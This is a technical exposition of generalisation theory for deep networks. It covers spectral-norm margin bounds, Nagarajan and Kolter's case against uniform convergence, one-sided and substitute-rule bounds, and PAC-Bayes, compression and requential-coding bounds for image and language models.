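On one reading, these results leave the classical theory intact. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that benign interpolation can't contradict its theorems, because they are mathematics. The theorems guarantee that learning carries over to unseen data only if the hypothesis class is rigid, and a network that fits random labels doesn't belong to a rigid class. Without the guarantee, a flexible class may still do well on the distributions that photographs come from.

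A vacuous bound doesn't predict that a network will fail, because it allows every error rate, including the low ones that networks achieve. Critics sometimes forget this. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a retrospective on the random-label experiments, argues, for example, that if the VC bounds were tight, no network with even 100,000 parameters should be useful on new data.

The theory still applies to held-out data. Inception trained without regularisers misclassified 14.25 per cent of the 10,000 CIFAR10 test images. If nobody used those images to choose the network, Hoeffding's inequality puts its true error between 12.9 and 15.6 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, however many weights it has.

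On the other reading, the theory has lost its value as an explanation and as advice, and the evidence for this is strong. Inception generalises, but not because its class is rigid. Under the finite-class theorem, a developer with 50,000 images and a target margin of 0.05 could use a class of at most about 2³⁵⁵ rules, enough for eleven 32-bit weights. By contrast, the best practice that Belkin and colleagues describe is to make the network large enough to fit its training data effortlessly. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that such cases show the classical theory has limited applicability.

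Both readings can be right, because a correct theorem can be useless for a particular network. How much was lost depends on what one wanted from the theory. According to the retrospective, researchers in early 2016 expected to find the sense in which realistic networks are simple and to derive practical bounds from it. A commenter there agrees that VC dimension is largely defunct for models of interesting data, but doubts that this matters much, since newer theories use other notions of generalisation. After the random-label experiments, a bound can explain Inception's success only if it uses something that differs between training on true labels and training on random ones, either the labels themselves or the weights that SGD found.

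## Bounds fitted to the trained model, and the case against uniform convergence

From 2017 on, theorists tried to repair the classical argument by looking at the weights that SGD finds. SGD starts from small random weights and stops soon after it fits the data, so it may reach only a small part of a network's hypothesis class. If that part has low enough capacity, uniform convergence over it could still explain why the network does well on new cases. There was a precedent in linear rules, which can shatter 10,000 cases when given a million measurements. For linear rules with weights of length 5 that fit the sample with a margin, the error bound was still only 0.114.

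The learner must fix the class before seeing the data, though, and nobody knows in advance how large the trained weights will be. The proofs therefore cover a series of limits on weight size, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, and divide the permitted failure probability among them. After training, one uses the bound for the smallest limit that the weights satisfy. This bound depends on the trained network, so it can be small after training on true labels and large after training on random ones.

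### What the spectral-norm bound measures

A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch an input. The ReLU function never increases the distance between two inputs, so the product of the layers' spectral norms limits how far the network's output can move when its input moves by one unit. If the product is small, the network can't assign different classes to two nearby inputs and give both a high score.

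A classification network computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest. Its margin on a case is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a bound that combines margins with spectral norms. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network and every γ above 0 satisfy, apart from constants and logarithms,

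true error ≤ (share of training cases with a margin of γ or less) + r × P × C/(γ√m) + √(ln(1/δ)/m)

- r is the typical length of an input.
- P is the product of the layers' spectral norms.
- C measures how far the weights are from reference weights that one chooses before training, such as zero or the initial weights. For each layer, add up the lengths of the changes in its units' incoming weights and divide by the layer's spectral norm. If the results are c₁, …, c_L, then C = (c₁^(2/3) + … + c_L^(2/3))^(3/2).
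- γ is the margin one asks for. A larger γ shrinks the second term, but more training cases then count as errors in the first.

Doubling all the weights in one layer doubles every score. The predictions stay the same, but the margins and P both double, so P/γ doesn't change. Margins alone are therefore uninformative. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR10 with true labels and with random ones, and the raw margins had similar distributions in both runs. After they divided the margins by the network's complexity, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller. On the same scale, MNIST looked easier than CIFAR10, and CIFAR100, which has 100 classes, looked about as hard as CIFAR10 with random labels. So this measure depends on the labels, unlike the VC dimension.

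They used the bound, which is numerically large, to compare data sets and did not report it as a single number. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017), by Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues, proves a similar bound in a different way. It replaces C with the number of layers, times the square root of the number of units per layer, times a distance between the trained and the initial weights. Suppose a network has five layers of 1,024 units, each layer with spectral norm 2, and the distance is 1. With inputs of length 10, a margin of 10 and 60,000 training cases, the main term is 5 × 32 × 32/√60,000, or about 21. With ten such layers, the product of the spectral norms would be 1,024 instead of 32, so the bound grows exponentially with depth.

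### Bounds that rise with more data

A large bound might still be useful if it rose and fell with the error. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested whether these bounds fall as the training set grows. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, one case at a time, until the margin was at least 10 on 99 per cent of the training cases. The test error fell roughly as m^−0.43, where m is the number of training cases. Both spectral-norm bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68, whereas even the old bounds that count parameters fall like 1/√m.

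The table shows what ten times as much data does to the test error and to the bounds, according to the rates they measured.

| Network | Test error multiplies by | Bounds multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| Five layers, one case per step | 0.37 | 4.8 |
| Five layers, 32 cases per step | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | 0.45 | 0.86 |

The bound rises because of the weights. With one case per step, the distance from the initial weights grew at least as fast as m^0.4 and the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to m, while the formula divides only by √m. Measuring distances from a different centre doesn't remove the growth. When Nagarajan and Kolter trained on two independent samples from the same starting point, the distance between the two results also grew with m, so any ball that contains the weights SGD reaches has to grow. A larger margin didn't help either,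 because setting γ to the median margin makes the first term of the bound 0.5, and the rest still grew as m^0.48.

The bounds are better with larger batches, as the second row shows, but they still fall more slowly than the error. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that small batches make the updates noisier, so the weights move further. With 16,384 training cases, smaller batches gave slightly lower test errors but bounds about a hundred times higher, so choosing the batch size by the bound would have produced a slightly worse network.

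The experiment is evidence against these particular bounds, but a different measure of the weights might not grow. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore looked for a case where every measure must fail.

### Reversing the noise

Their theorem concerns a linear rule, which papayas can illustrate. Let y = 1 for a good papaya and y = −1 for a bad one. One measurement, the signal, is exactly 0.0632 × y. The newcomer also records a million chemical traces unrelated to taste. These are independent and normally distributed around 0, with variances that add up to 32. The learner starts with all weights at 0 and takes one gradient step on 1,000 papayas. To get each measurement's weight, this step multiplies its value for each papaya by that papaya's y and adds up the results. The rule calls a papaya good if the weighted sum of its measurements is positive.

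For any papaya, the signal contributes 1,000 × 0.0632² ≈ 4 towards the correct verdict. If the learner has tasted the papaya, its own traces are part of the weights, and multiplying them by themselves adds about 32. The traces of different papayas are almost unrelated, so the other 999 add only a random amount of about 1 in either direction.

| Papaya | From the signal | From the traces | Total in favour of the correct verdict |
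|---|---|---|---|
| Tasted | 4 | 32 | About 36 |
| New | 4 | About 0 | About 4 |
| Tasted, with its traces reversed | 4 | −32 | About −28 |

The rule gets every tasted papaya right and misjudges only about 4 new ones in 100,000. But if we reverse the sign of every trace in the sample S, keeping each papaya's signal and taste, we get a sample S′ on which the rule is wrong about every papaya.

No shopper would ever meet S′, and the rule is no worse for failing on it. For uniform convergence it is fatal, because the traces are as likely to be positive as negative, and S′ is therefore exactly as probable a sample as S. A defender of uniform convergence has two concessions to use. The guarantee may fail on a share δ of all samples, so the defender can discard the most awkward ones. The defender can also cut the hypothesis class down to the rules that the learner returns on the samples that remain.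 No valid bound could use a smaller class. The proof shows that even this class fails:

1. A random sample S is among the discarded ones with probability at most δ.
2. S′ has the same distribution as S, so it is among the discarded ones with probability at most δ.
3. The rule hₛ has a true risk above some tiny ε with probability at most δ.
4. It gets some papaya in S′ right with probability less than δ.

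If δ is at most 1/4, these probabilities add up to less than 1, so there is a sample S for which none of the four events happens. Its rule hₛ belongs to the reduced class, and S′ is one of the samples on which the guarantee must hold. Since hₛ has a true risk of at most ε and an empirical risk of 1 on S′, the gap between the two is at least 1 − ε. A bound on |L(h) − Lₛ(h)| for the whole class is therefore almost 1, even if every rule in the class is nearly perfect on new papayas.

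The argument also covers bounds whose value depends on the rule, such as the spectral-norm bounds, because most samples S produce a rule that fails on S′. In the papaya example, the weight vector has length 190, the inputs have length 5.7 and the margin is 36, so the bound for linear rules, 2Br/√m divided by the margin, is 1.9. In the theorem the signal is 2/√m and the length of the weight vector grows in proportion to √m, so the bound stays at 1.9 at every sample size. Deleting the traces from the rule would leave a single weight and give an excellent bound, but it would apply to a different rule.

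### Two spheres

Nagarajan and Kolter repeated the idea with an ordinary network, because real networks train for more than one gradient step and most data don't have a million irrelevant coordinates. They drew points with 1,000 coordinates from two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.1, and trained a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLU units to tell the spheres apart. As the number of training points m grew from 4,096 to 65,536, the test error fell like 1/√m.

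Moving each training point straight out or in to the other sphere and swapping its label produces the bad sample. The new points are again spread evenly over the two spheres, so they too form an ordinary sample. The network misclassified all of them, even when there were 60,000. Pictures show that this happens because the boundary between the classes bulges around each training point far enough to include the nearest point of the other sphere. Around random test points, the boundary mostly runs between the spheres, where it should.

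This part rests on measurement, since nobody has a formula for what SGD finds here. The result also depends on the set-up. With an outer radius of 2, the network classified both the test data and the bad sample perfectly, and the effect weakens when there are too many training points for the size of the network. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many small, sample-specific irregularities. They add that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

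### The harmless direction

In these examples the rule's empirical risk on S′ is much higher than its true risk, the reverse of the usual gap. This does no harm in the classical proof, which only needs an upper bound on L(h) − Lₛ(h) that holds for every h in H. In 2020 Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro pointed out in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* that no construction of this kind can rule out such a one-sided bound.

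If a learner usually returns a rule with a true risk of at most ε, we can keep only the samples from which it does so and consider the class of rules it returns from them. This class has a one-sided uniform bound of ε, since L(h) − Lₛ(h) is at most ε for every rule h in the class and every sample, because Lₛ(h) is never negative.

But picking out those samples requires already knowing that the learner does well on most of them, which is what needed explaining. Nagarajan and Kolter had anticipated the reply. They accept that their theorem does not apply to purely one-sided bounds, but answer that the existing techniques all limit the gap in both directions. PAC-Bayes bounds, which concern random mixtures of rules, look one-sided, but in the example with the reversed noise, one common way of turning them into guarantees for a single rule gives a value of at least about 0.2. A one-sided bound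 can therefore avoid the theorem, but only with a proof technique that treats the two directions differently. Ebtekar and colleagues note that some recent methods do this and can be much tighter in one direction.

### A substitute for the learned rule

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, kept the two-sided guarantee and applied it to another rule. Besides the learned rule h, they consider a substitute Q that does about as well on new cases but depends less on the accidents of the sample. The gap of h then splits into three parts:

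L(h) − Lₛ(h) = [L(h) − L(Q)] + [L(Q) − Lₛ(Q)] + [Lₛ(Q) − Lₛ(h)]

Uniform convergence only has to control the part in the middle. Take the island where the newcomer predicts sweetness from softness and 100,000 faint chemical traces, using the smallest weights that fit 1,000 noisy papayas exactly. The substitute is the smallest set of weights that would fit the same papayas if their sweetness contained no noise. Nobody can calculate it, but it only has to exist in the proof, like the second sample in the argument of Vapnik and Chervonenkis. The parts then come out as follows:

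- L(h) − L(Q) is the harm that fitting the noise does on new papayas, about 0.011σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise.
- L(Q) − Lₛ(Q) is close to 0, apart from chance variation.
- Lₛ(Q) − Lₛ(h) is about σ², because h fits every papaya exactly while Q misses each one by its noise.

They add up to about 1.01σ², which is h's actual gap. However, uniform convergence supplies only the small middle part, and the estimate of the harm comes from the earlier direct analysis of benign overfitting. Negrea and colleagues acknowledge that uniform convergence covers only part of their explanation. They first claimed slightly weaker conditions than that earlier analysis, but Alexander Tsigler found an error, and the corrected theorem assumes the same conditions.

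In another example, they build the substitute by discarding part of the data. Suppose each papaya has 60 yes-or-no measurements and tastes good if at most 30 answers are yes. The learner returns a rule that is correct except on the opposite of each tasted papaya, the one with all 60 answers reversed. After 1,000 tastings, the rule's true risk is below 10⁻¹⁴, but it is wrong on every papaya in a sample of those opposites. The substitute keeps only the last 40 answers of each tasted papaya and averages over random values for the other 20. Using this substitute, they prove that the original rule's expected gap is at most 0.01.

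The method requires judgement about how much information about the sample the substitute should discard. If it discards none, the substitute is h itself, and if it discards all of it, the equation reduces to the gap equalling itself. Useful substitutes lie in between, and in both examples the proof relied on detailed knowledge of the learner and the distribution to find one.

### Only the rules that fit

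Zhou and colleagues changed which rules the guarantee covers. They studied linear regression with a few useful measurements and a great many faint ones, which they call junk. In this setting, the smallest-weight solution overfits benignly and its risk approaches σ².

They first confirmed that the usual approaches fail there. Among all weight vectors no longer than the learned one, the largest gap between sample error and true risk grows without limit as the sample grows. The trick with the reversed noise rules out every other class too. If sweetness is pure noise, a rule that fits the sample with all measurements reversed predicts −y for a papaya with sweetness y. Its average squared error on the original sample is therefore 4σ², while its true risk is close to σ², so any two-sided bound is at least about 3σ².

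Then they looked only at weight vectors that fit the sample exactly. The classical bound for a class with a perfect rule uses the same restriction. Here no rule is perfect, so the bound can't fall to 0, but it may fall to σ². A plausible formula for the largest true risk among the rules that fit the sample with weights of length at most B is

B² × (average squared length of an input)/m

For the island with the 100,000 traces, the shortest weights that fit 1,000 papayas have a squared length of about 100σ², mostly from fitting noise, and the average squared length of an input is 11. The formula gives 1.1σ², compared with an actual risk of about 1.01σ². A formula of this form already existed, but its published proof gives a bound with a factor of 200,000(log m)³ in front, and the factor must be exactly 1 to explain benign overfitting.

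Zhou and colleagues proved the sharp version for their setting, in the limit of infinitely many junk measurements. If the learner returns any weights that fit the sample and are at most α times as long as the shortest ones that do, the worst possible risk approaches α²σ². Weights 10 per cent longer than the shortest ones can therefore raise the risk by up to 21 per cent. The guarantee requires both short weights and a perfect fit. In 2021 Frederic Koehler and the same three researchers extended the result to linear regression on normally distributed data in general. Their bound replaces the length limit with a measure of the width of an arbitrary class, and it recovers the known conditions for benign overfitting in that case.

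Even a one-sided bound needs the restriction to rules that fit. Zhou and colleagues conjectured this, and Ebtekar and colleagues proved it in 2026. In a finite sample, some direction always varies less among the tasted papayas than in the population, so a long weight vector along that direction has a lower error on the sample than in the population. The gap is about √(λ/m) times the squared length of the weights, where λ is the total variance of the junk. With λ = 10 and m = 1,000, this is about 10σ², and it grows without limit as m does. So one-sided bounds hold for the rules that a good learner returns, as in the argument about discarded samples, but not for all the rules with weights as short as theirs.

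### Ten thousand trained networks

These theorems concern linear rules. In a 2020 study of neural networks, Yiding Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 of the proposed measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. They varied seven training choices, including width, depth, batch size and weight decay, trained all the networks to the same loss, and checked whether each measure ranked them in the order of their generalisation gaps. Many measures based on norms did badly. The spectral-norm measure tended to be larger for networks with smaller gaps, in line with what Nagarajan and Kolter had seen when they varied the batch size. The best measures were based on how much one can disturb the trained weights before the training error rises, an idea that also underlies PAC-Bayes bounds.

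Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues objected in the same year that an average over thousands of comparisons can hide systematic failures. A measure might follow the gap when the width changes, move the wrong way whenever the learning rate changes, and still have a good average score. They therefore judged each measure by the setting in which it did worst, and found that none predicted the direction of change better than a coin toss. This is a demanding test, but a measure that explains why networks generalise ought to pass it. Ebtekar and colleagues consider it still unclear, after much investigation, whether explanations based on small classes apply to practical networks at all.

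### When a tight bound can exist

Peter Bartlett and Philip Long proved a limit in 2021 on bounds for the smallest-weight solution in linear regression. If a valid bound uses only the learned rule, the sample size and δ, and doesn't get much worse with more data, then on some distributions it stays above a positive constant while the true excess risk goes to 0. The theorem covers one-sided bounds too. It is compatible with the bound for rules that fit the sample, because that bound holds only for normally distributed data and also uses the size of the inputs.

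In 2024, Michael Gastpar and colleagues proved that when the class is very flexible, no bound that uses only the sample and the learned rule can be uniformly tight, meaning close to the true risk for all learners and all distributions. The 2²⁰⁰ islands from the no-free-lunch proof show why. Suppose that all of them are equally likely and that two learners each taste 100 papayas. One has a friend on the island who knows every kind, and returns the true rule. The other records the results for the kinds it tasted and tosses a coin for each of the rest. Any given pair of a sample and a rule that fits it is equally likely to come from either learner, so nobody can tell from the pair which one produced it. Yet the first learner never errs and the second misjudges about 30 per cent of papayas, so a number calculated from the pair can't be close to the true risk of both.

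The obvious remedy is to let the bound depend on the learning algorithm too. Gastpar and colleagues found a trade-off here, since an algorithm that does well on certain distributions can't have a uniformly tight bound. For example, suppose each papaya has 30 yes-or-no measurements, and it tastes good if and only if an even number of the measurements on some unknown list are yes. There are 2³⁰ possible lists, and each informative tasting halves the number that fit the results so far. After 29 such tastings, two lists remain, and any two lists disagree about exactly half of all papayas.

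A learner who prefers shorter lists will do well on islands where few measurements matter. But if all lists are equally likely, the learner's true risk at this point is 0 or 1/2 with equal probability, and we can't tell which from the sample. Any estimate of the risk will therefore be off by at least 1/4 at least half the time, even if we know exactly how the learner chooses. A learner who ignored the tastings and tossed a coin for every papaya would have a risk of 1/2 on every island, so a bound of 1/2 would be exact but useless.

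In a 2025 sequel, Gastpar and colleagues asked which algorithms have tight bounds for a given collection of distributions. Stable algorithms do, but those whose preferences make them unstable, like the learner with the lists, may not. The answer depends on how much the true risk still varies once the sample is known. If it varies a lot, no calculation on the training sample can give a tight bound.

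More data from the same source can supply it. Nagarajan (2021) ends his thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, with a method that estimates a network's error from unlabelled cases without any measure of complexity, and he describes it as remarkably precise. In the example with the lists, ten fresh tastings would be enough to tell the two candidates apart about 999 times in 1,000.

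## A penalty instead of a limit: structural risk minimisation, description length and PAC-Bayes

A learner who fixes a single class gives up every rule outside it before seeing any data. Structural risk minimisation (SRM), which Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed in 1974, is less restrictive. The learner sets up a sequence of classes H₁, H₂, H₃ and so on, each containing the one before, and may return a rule from any of them. To be chosen, a rule from a larger class has to fit the sample better than one from a smaller class.

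### Letting the sample choose the class

Take the newcomer with 10,000 papayas who divides the square into n × n cells and labels each cell good or bad. Instead of guessing n, the newcomer can consider every grid from 1 × 1 to 100 × 100 and give each one a hundredth of the permitted failure probability δ. (Most of these grids don't contain one another, but the proof doesn't need that.) There are 2^(n²) rules on an n × n grid, so by the finite-class theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule on every grid has a gap of at most

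√((n² ln 2 + ln(200/δ))/(2m))

SRM adds this number to each rule's empirical risk as a penalty and returns the rule with the smallest sum. On the island where papayas taste good when softness exceeds colour, that rule uses a grid of about 10 × 10 and has a true risk of 0.05. The best grid, 40 × 40, has a true risk of 0.013. SRM chooses a coarser grid because the penalty has to hold for noisy islands too.

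Considering a hundred grids instead of one raises the margin for the 7 × 7 grid, at 95 per cent confidence, only from 0.043 to 0.046, because the number of classes appears inside a logarithm. The sequence of classes can be infinite, as long as the shares of δ add up to no more than δ. The classes together may then have an infinite VC dimension, as polynomials of all degrees do. The number of cases needed to do nearly as well as a particular rule now depends on that rule, and no single number is enough for all of them. This guarantee is weaker than the one in the fundamental theorem, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. However, no sequence of classes with finite VC dimensions covers all functions on the papaya square.

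Sterkenburg argued that a learner has reason to keep the class simple, and extends the argument to SRM. A learner who wants a guarantee with a very flexible class has to trade some fit for simplicity, whether or not the truth is simple. The learner still has to choose the order of the classes. If we flip every rule's prediction in every class for papayas with an odd sixth decimal, the penalties stay the same, but the sequence begins with rules nobody would propose.

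### A weight for every rule

SRM's classes can be as small as a single rule. Give each rule h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, so that the weights add up to at most 1, and allow the guarantee for h to fail with probability P(h)δ. The one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality says that the true risk of a fixed rule exceeds its empirical risk by t or more with probability at most exp(−2mt²). Setting this equal to P(h)δ and solving for t gives each rule its own margin. By the union bound, the probability that any rule exceeds its margin is at most the sum of all the P(h)δ, which is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

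L(h) ≤ Lₛ(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2m))

If all rules in a finite class have the same weight, the bound is the same as in the finite-class theorem. Otherwise, rules with more weight get a tighter bound, and the total number of rules no longer matters. The weights don't have to express anyone's beliefs. The bound holds for any P that doesn't depend on the sample, though a poor choice makes it loose.

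One way to assign weights is by description length. Choose a code in which no description is the beginning of another, and give a rule with a b-bit description the weight 2⁻ᵇ. These weights add up to at most 1, because 2⁻ᵇ is the probability that a series of coin tosses begins with that description, and no series can begin with two of them. The term ln(1/P(h)) is then b × ln 2. For 50,000 cases and 95 per cent confidence, the bound allows these gaps:

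| Length of the description | Largest gap |
|---|---|
| 355 bits | 0.05 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.26 |
| 100,000 bits | 0.83 |
| 1,000,000 bits | 2.6 (vacuous) |

The bound becomes vacuous at about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes. A network with a million 32-bit weights is 32 million bits, but a trained network may compress to far less. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes training a network with any optimiser, measuring its training error, compressing the network, and putting the file size into the formula, with a small correction because files are not prefix-free codes.

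Unlike the VC dimension, this measure differs between true and random labels. A network that reproduces random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes has to contain those labels, which take about 166,000 bits. A code fixed in advance is very unlikely to shorten them noticeably. The bound on the gap is then at least 1.07, which is consistent with the actual gap of 0.90.

### Paying for a range of rules

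The weighted bound is useless for thresholds if P spreads its weight evenly over all numbers between 0 and 1, because each threshold then has a weight of 0. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in 1998, avoid this problem by applying to a randomised rule. The learner fixes P, called the prior, before seeing the data. After seeing the data, it chooses a probability distribution Q over the rules, called the posterior, and draws a rule from Q for each prediction. The terms come from Bayesian statistics, but the learner may choose Q in any way.

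The penalty is now the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over rules drawn from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once, the average true risk is at most

the average empirical risk + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ))/(2m))

Suppose the prior is spread evenly over all thresholds and the posterior evenly over those between 0.60 and 0.61. The divergence is ln 100 ≈ 4.6, so with 1,000 papayas the average true risk is at most 0.077 above the average empirical risk. Narrowing the interval to a tenth of its width adds 2.3 to the divergence. The penalty is therefore smaller when a wide range of rules all fit well than when the posterior must be narrow. If Q puts all its weight on a single rule h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), as in the weighted bound.

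Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, present a general theorem from which a bound of this kind follows in three steps:

1. For any function φ of the rules, the average of φ under Q minus KL(Q‖P) equals the average under Q of ln(exp(φ(h)) × P(h)/Q(h)). An average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average, so this is at most the logarithm of the average of exp(φ(h)) under P.
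2. Let φ(h) be λ(L(h) − Lₛ(h)) for a fixed positive number λ. Because P doesn't depend on the sample, we can average over samples for each rule separately. By the same step as in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality, the result is at most exp(λ²/(8m)).
3. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ the average of exp(φ(h)) under P is at most exp(λ²/(8m))/δ on the sample we have.

Putting the steps together and dividing by λ shows that the average true risk is at most

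the average empirical risk + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/λ + λ/(8m)

This bound is due to Olivier Catoni. Step 1 holds for every Q, so the proof needs no union bound over posteriors. The best λ depends on the divergence, which the learner knows only after training, so fixing λ beforehand makes the bound looser. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses a newer version in which the learner can choose λ after training with no added penalty in the bound.

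### Which network the bound covers

In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used PAC-Bayes to get a non-vacuous bound for a network with 471,000 weights, trained on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They added random noise to every weight, then adjusted the weights and the amounts of noise to minimise the bound. The divergence was about 5,100, equivalent to 7,400 bits. The bound on the error rate was 16.1 per cent, and the randomised network's test error was 3.4 per cent. With random labels the bound was vacuous. The bound applies to the noisy network, not the one that SGD found, and Nagarajan and Kolter's example shows that one common way of transferring it to a single network can fail.

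Compression is the other main route. In 2019, Wenda Zhou and colleagues compressed an ImageNet network to less than half a megabyte and bounded its error at 96.5 per cent, compared with 99.9 per cent for random guessing. In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues restricted training to a few directions in parameter space and stored the trained networks in few bits. Their bound on the error for CIFAR10 was 58.2 per cent. It fell to 16.6 per cent when they used part of the training data to choose the prior and calculated the bound on the rest.

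These bounds apply to altered networks. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) bounds the error of the original network by comparing it with a substitute that has a good bound of its own. The original can misclassify an image only if the substitute also misclassifies it or the two disagree. Its error rate is therefore at most the substitute's error rate plus the rate of disagreement, which one can estimate from unlabelled images. For a standard CIFAR10 network with a test error of 5.8 per cent, the bound was 28.1 per cent with a PAC-Bayes substitute and 35.1 per cent with a compressed one. A bound based on the size of the weights gave 3.8 × 10²¹ per cent for the same network.

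| Source | Data | Network covered | Error from guessing (%) | Bound on error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | MNIST, two groups of digits | Randomised | 50 | 16.1 |
| Wenda Zhou and colleagues | ImageNet | Compressed | 99.9 | 96.5 |
| Lotfi and colleagues, prior without data | CIFAR10 | Compressed | 90 | 58.2 |
| Lotfi and colleagues, prior from part of the data | CIFAR10 | Compressed | 90 | 16.6 |
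| Bazinet and colleagues, prior from part of the data | CIFAR10 | Original | 90 | 28.1 |

On CIFAR10, the smallest bounds come from priors that have already learned most of the task. Bazinet and colleagues first trained their PAC-Bayes substitute on 60 or 70 per cent of the training set, and it then diverged from the prior by only 1.6. Their compressed substitute learned from half of the data first, and what it learned afterwards could be described in about 30 bytes. They note that this further training improved it only marginally, if at all, so the remaining data acted almost as a test set for a network that was already trained. This is a legitimate way to certify a network, but it doesn't explain how the network learned from the earlier data. It also gives a weaker guarantee than an ordinary test, because 10,000 labelled test images would bound the original network's error at 7.4 per cent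 with the same confidence.

### Bounds for language models

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its loss on each token is usually ln(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that gives equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary has a loss of about 10.8 on every token.

Lotfi and colleagues published the first non-vacuous bounds for language models in 2024. Their bound for a compressed model of GPT-2's size was 12.1 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for uniform guessing. They treated each document as one case. Later work by the same group treats each token as a case, which gives billions of cases instead of millions. Because the tokens in a text depend on one another, the newer theorem compares the loss on each training token with the expected loss on a token redrawn after the same preceding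 text. This is a narrower claim than one about new documents.

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, use a bound of this kind. Let C be the length of the model's description, times ln 2, divided by the number of training tokens, and let V be the size of the vocabulary. Apart from a tiny term for the confidence level, the bound adds

C × ln V + (Σ + √2) × √C

to the training loss, where Σ depends on how much the losses vary. Many developers train with about 20 tokens per weight, which gives roughly the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. The table shows what the description then costs, leaving out the part with Σ.

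| Bits per weight in the description | Added to the training loss |
|---|---|
| 32 | 13.5 (vacuous) |
| 4 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.6 |

Marc Finzi and colleagues set the previous record in 2025 by rounding each weight to 4 bits. Qiu and colleagues get close to 1 bit per weight by describing the training instead of the weights. A student model generates candidate batches of text from a known random seed. A teacher model trains on real text and selects one of the candidates so that the selected batch is a random draw from the teacher's distribution. The student then trains on that batch. Anyone who knows the starting point and the number of the selected candidate at each step can rebuild the student exactly, so the list of those numbers is a complete description of it. Recording each selection takes few bits when the two models assign similar probabilities to text, however large they are.

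These bounds are the best so far for models with billions of weights trained at 20 tokens per weight, and they become tighter as the models grow. Among all but the smallest models, the description length per weight falls as a power of the number of weights. If this continues, the bound on the generalisation gap will shrink to zero. The bounds cover the student, not the teacher, which was trained on real text in the ordinary way. Qiu and colleagues calculate only the length of the description, which is all the bound requires. They don't produce the description itself, because finding the right candidates would take time exponential in the divergence between the two models.

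Other researchers describe only what changes after pretraining. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats the pretrained model as given and compresses the update to its weights. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) leaves the weights alone and bounds the generalisation gap when only the prompt is chosen. With 500 examples, a uniform prior over the 50,257¹⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens gives a vacuous bound of 1.04. If a prior that favours sensible prompts can describe the chosen one in 2 bits per token, the bound falls to 0.38.

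### Do language models fit their training data perfectly?

Image classifiers can fit every training label, but a large language model usually can't during pretraining. Suppose even the best possible prediction leaves about 4 bits of uncertainty per token. With 20 tokens per weight, the model would have to store 80 bits in each weight to reproduce its training text, and a weight holds at most 32. Qiu and colleagues cite an estimate that language models can in practice store about 4 bits per weight. Wilson notes that language models often have fewer parameters than data points.

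So the puzzle of harmless interpolation mostly doesn't arise here. If a model sees each text once, the loss on each new batch, measured before the model trains on it, is also a fair test on unseen data. Models can still memorise passages that occur many times, and later training on a small data set may come much closer to a perfect fit.

Repeating the data brings back ordinary overfitting, except that complexity is measured by the amount of information the model has taken in instead of its number of weights. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model on the same 100 million tokens many times, the training loss kept falling, but the penalty for description length rose faster, so the bound was best after about one pass.

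### Wilson's case that the old tools are enough

Wilson, who also worked on prequential coding and on Lotfi's bounds, argues that neural networks never required us to rethink generalisation. He says a learner should keep a very flexible class and prefer some rules in it to others, rather than exclude rules, and he calls this preference a soft inductive bias. SRM already included such a preference, but its users mostly wanted to keep the VC dimension low, whereas Wilson wants models that can fit anything, including noise.

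His simplest example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty of 2ʲ times the square of the coefficient of xʲ. Because the penalty is heavier on higher powers, the polynomial fits smooth data with a smooth curve, yet it can also fit pure noise exactly. In another experiment he compared polynomials of degree 2 and degree 15 with a polynomial of degree 15 whose penalty grows with the power. The penalised polynomial did as well as the others or better on three problems of different difficulty, with 10 to 100 data points. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method, also fitted CIFAR10 with corrupted labels perfectly, and its test accuracy declined gradually as the corruption increased, much as a neural network's does.

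Wilson then argues that the weighted bound and PAC-Bayes describe this behaviour formally, because they depend on which rules are likely under the prior and not on how many there are. He also claims that larger networks are more strongly biased towards simple solutions, since weight settings that tolerate disturbance take up a larger share of the possible weights. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until the training loss was low, and the resulting networks generalised nearly as well as networks trained with SGD. Results with the requential code also support him, since at a fixed loss the description became shorter as the number of weights grew a hundredfold.

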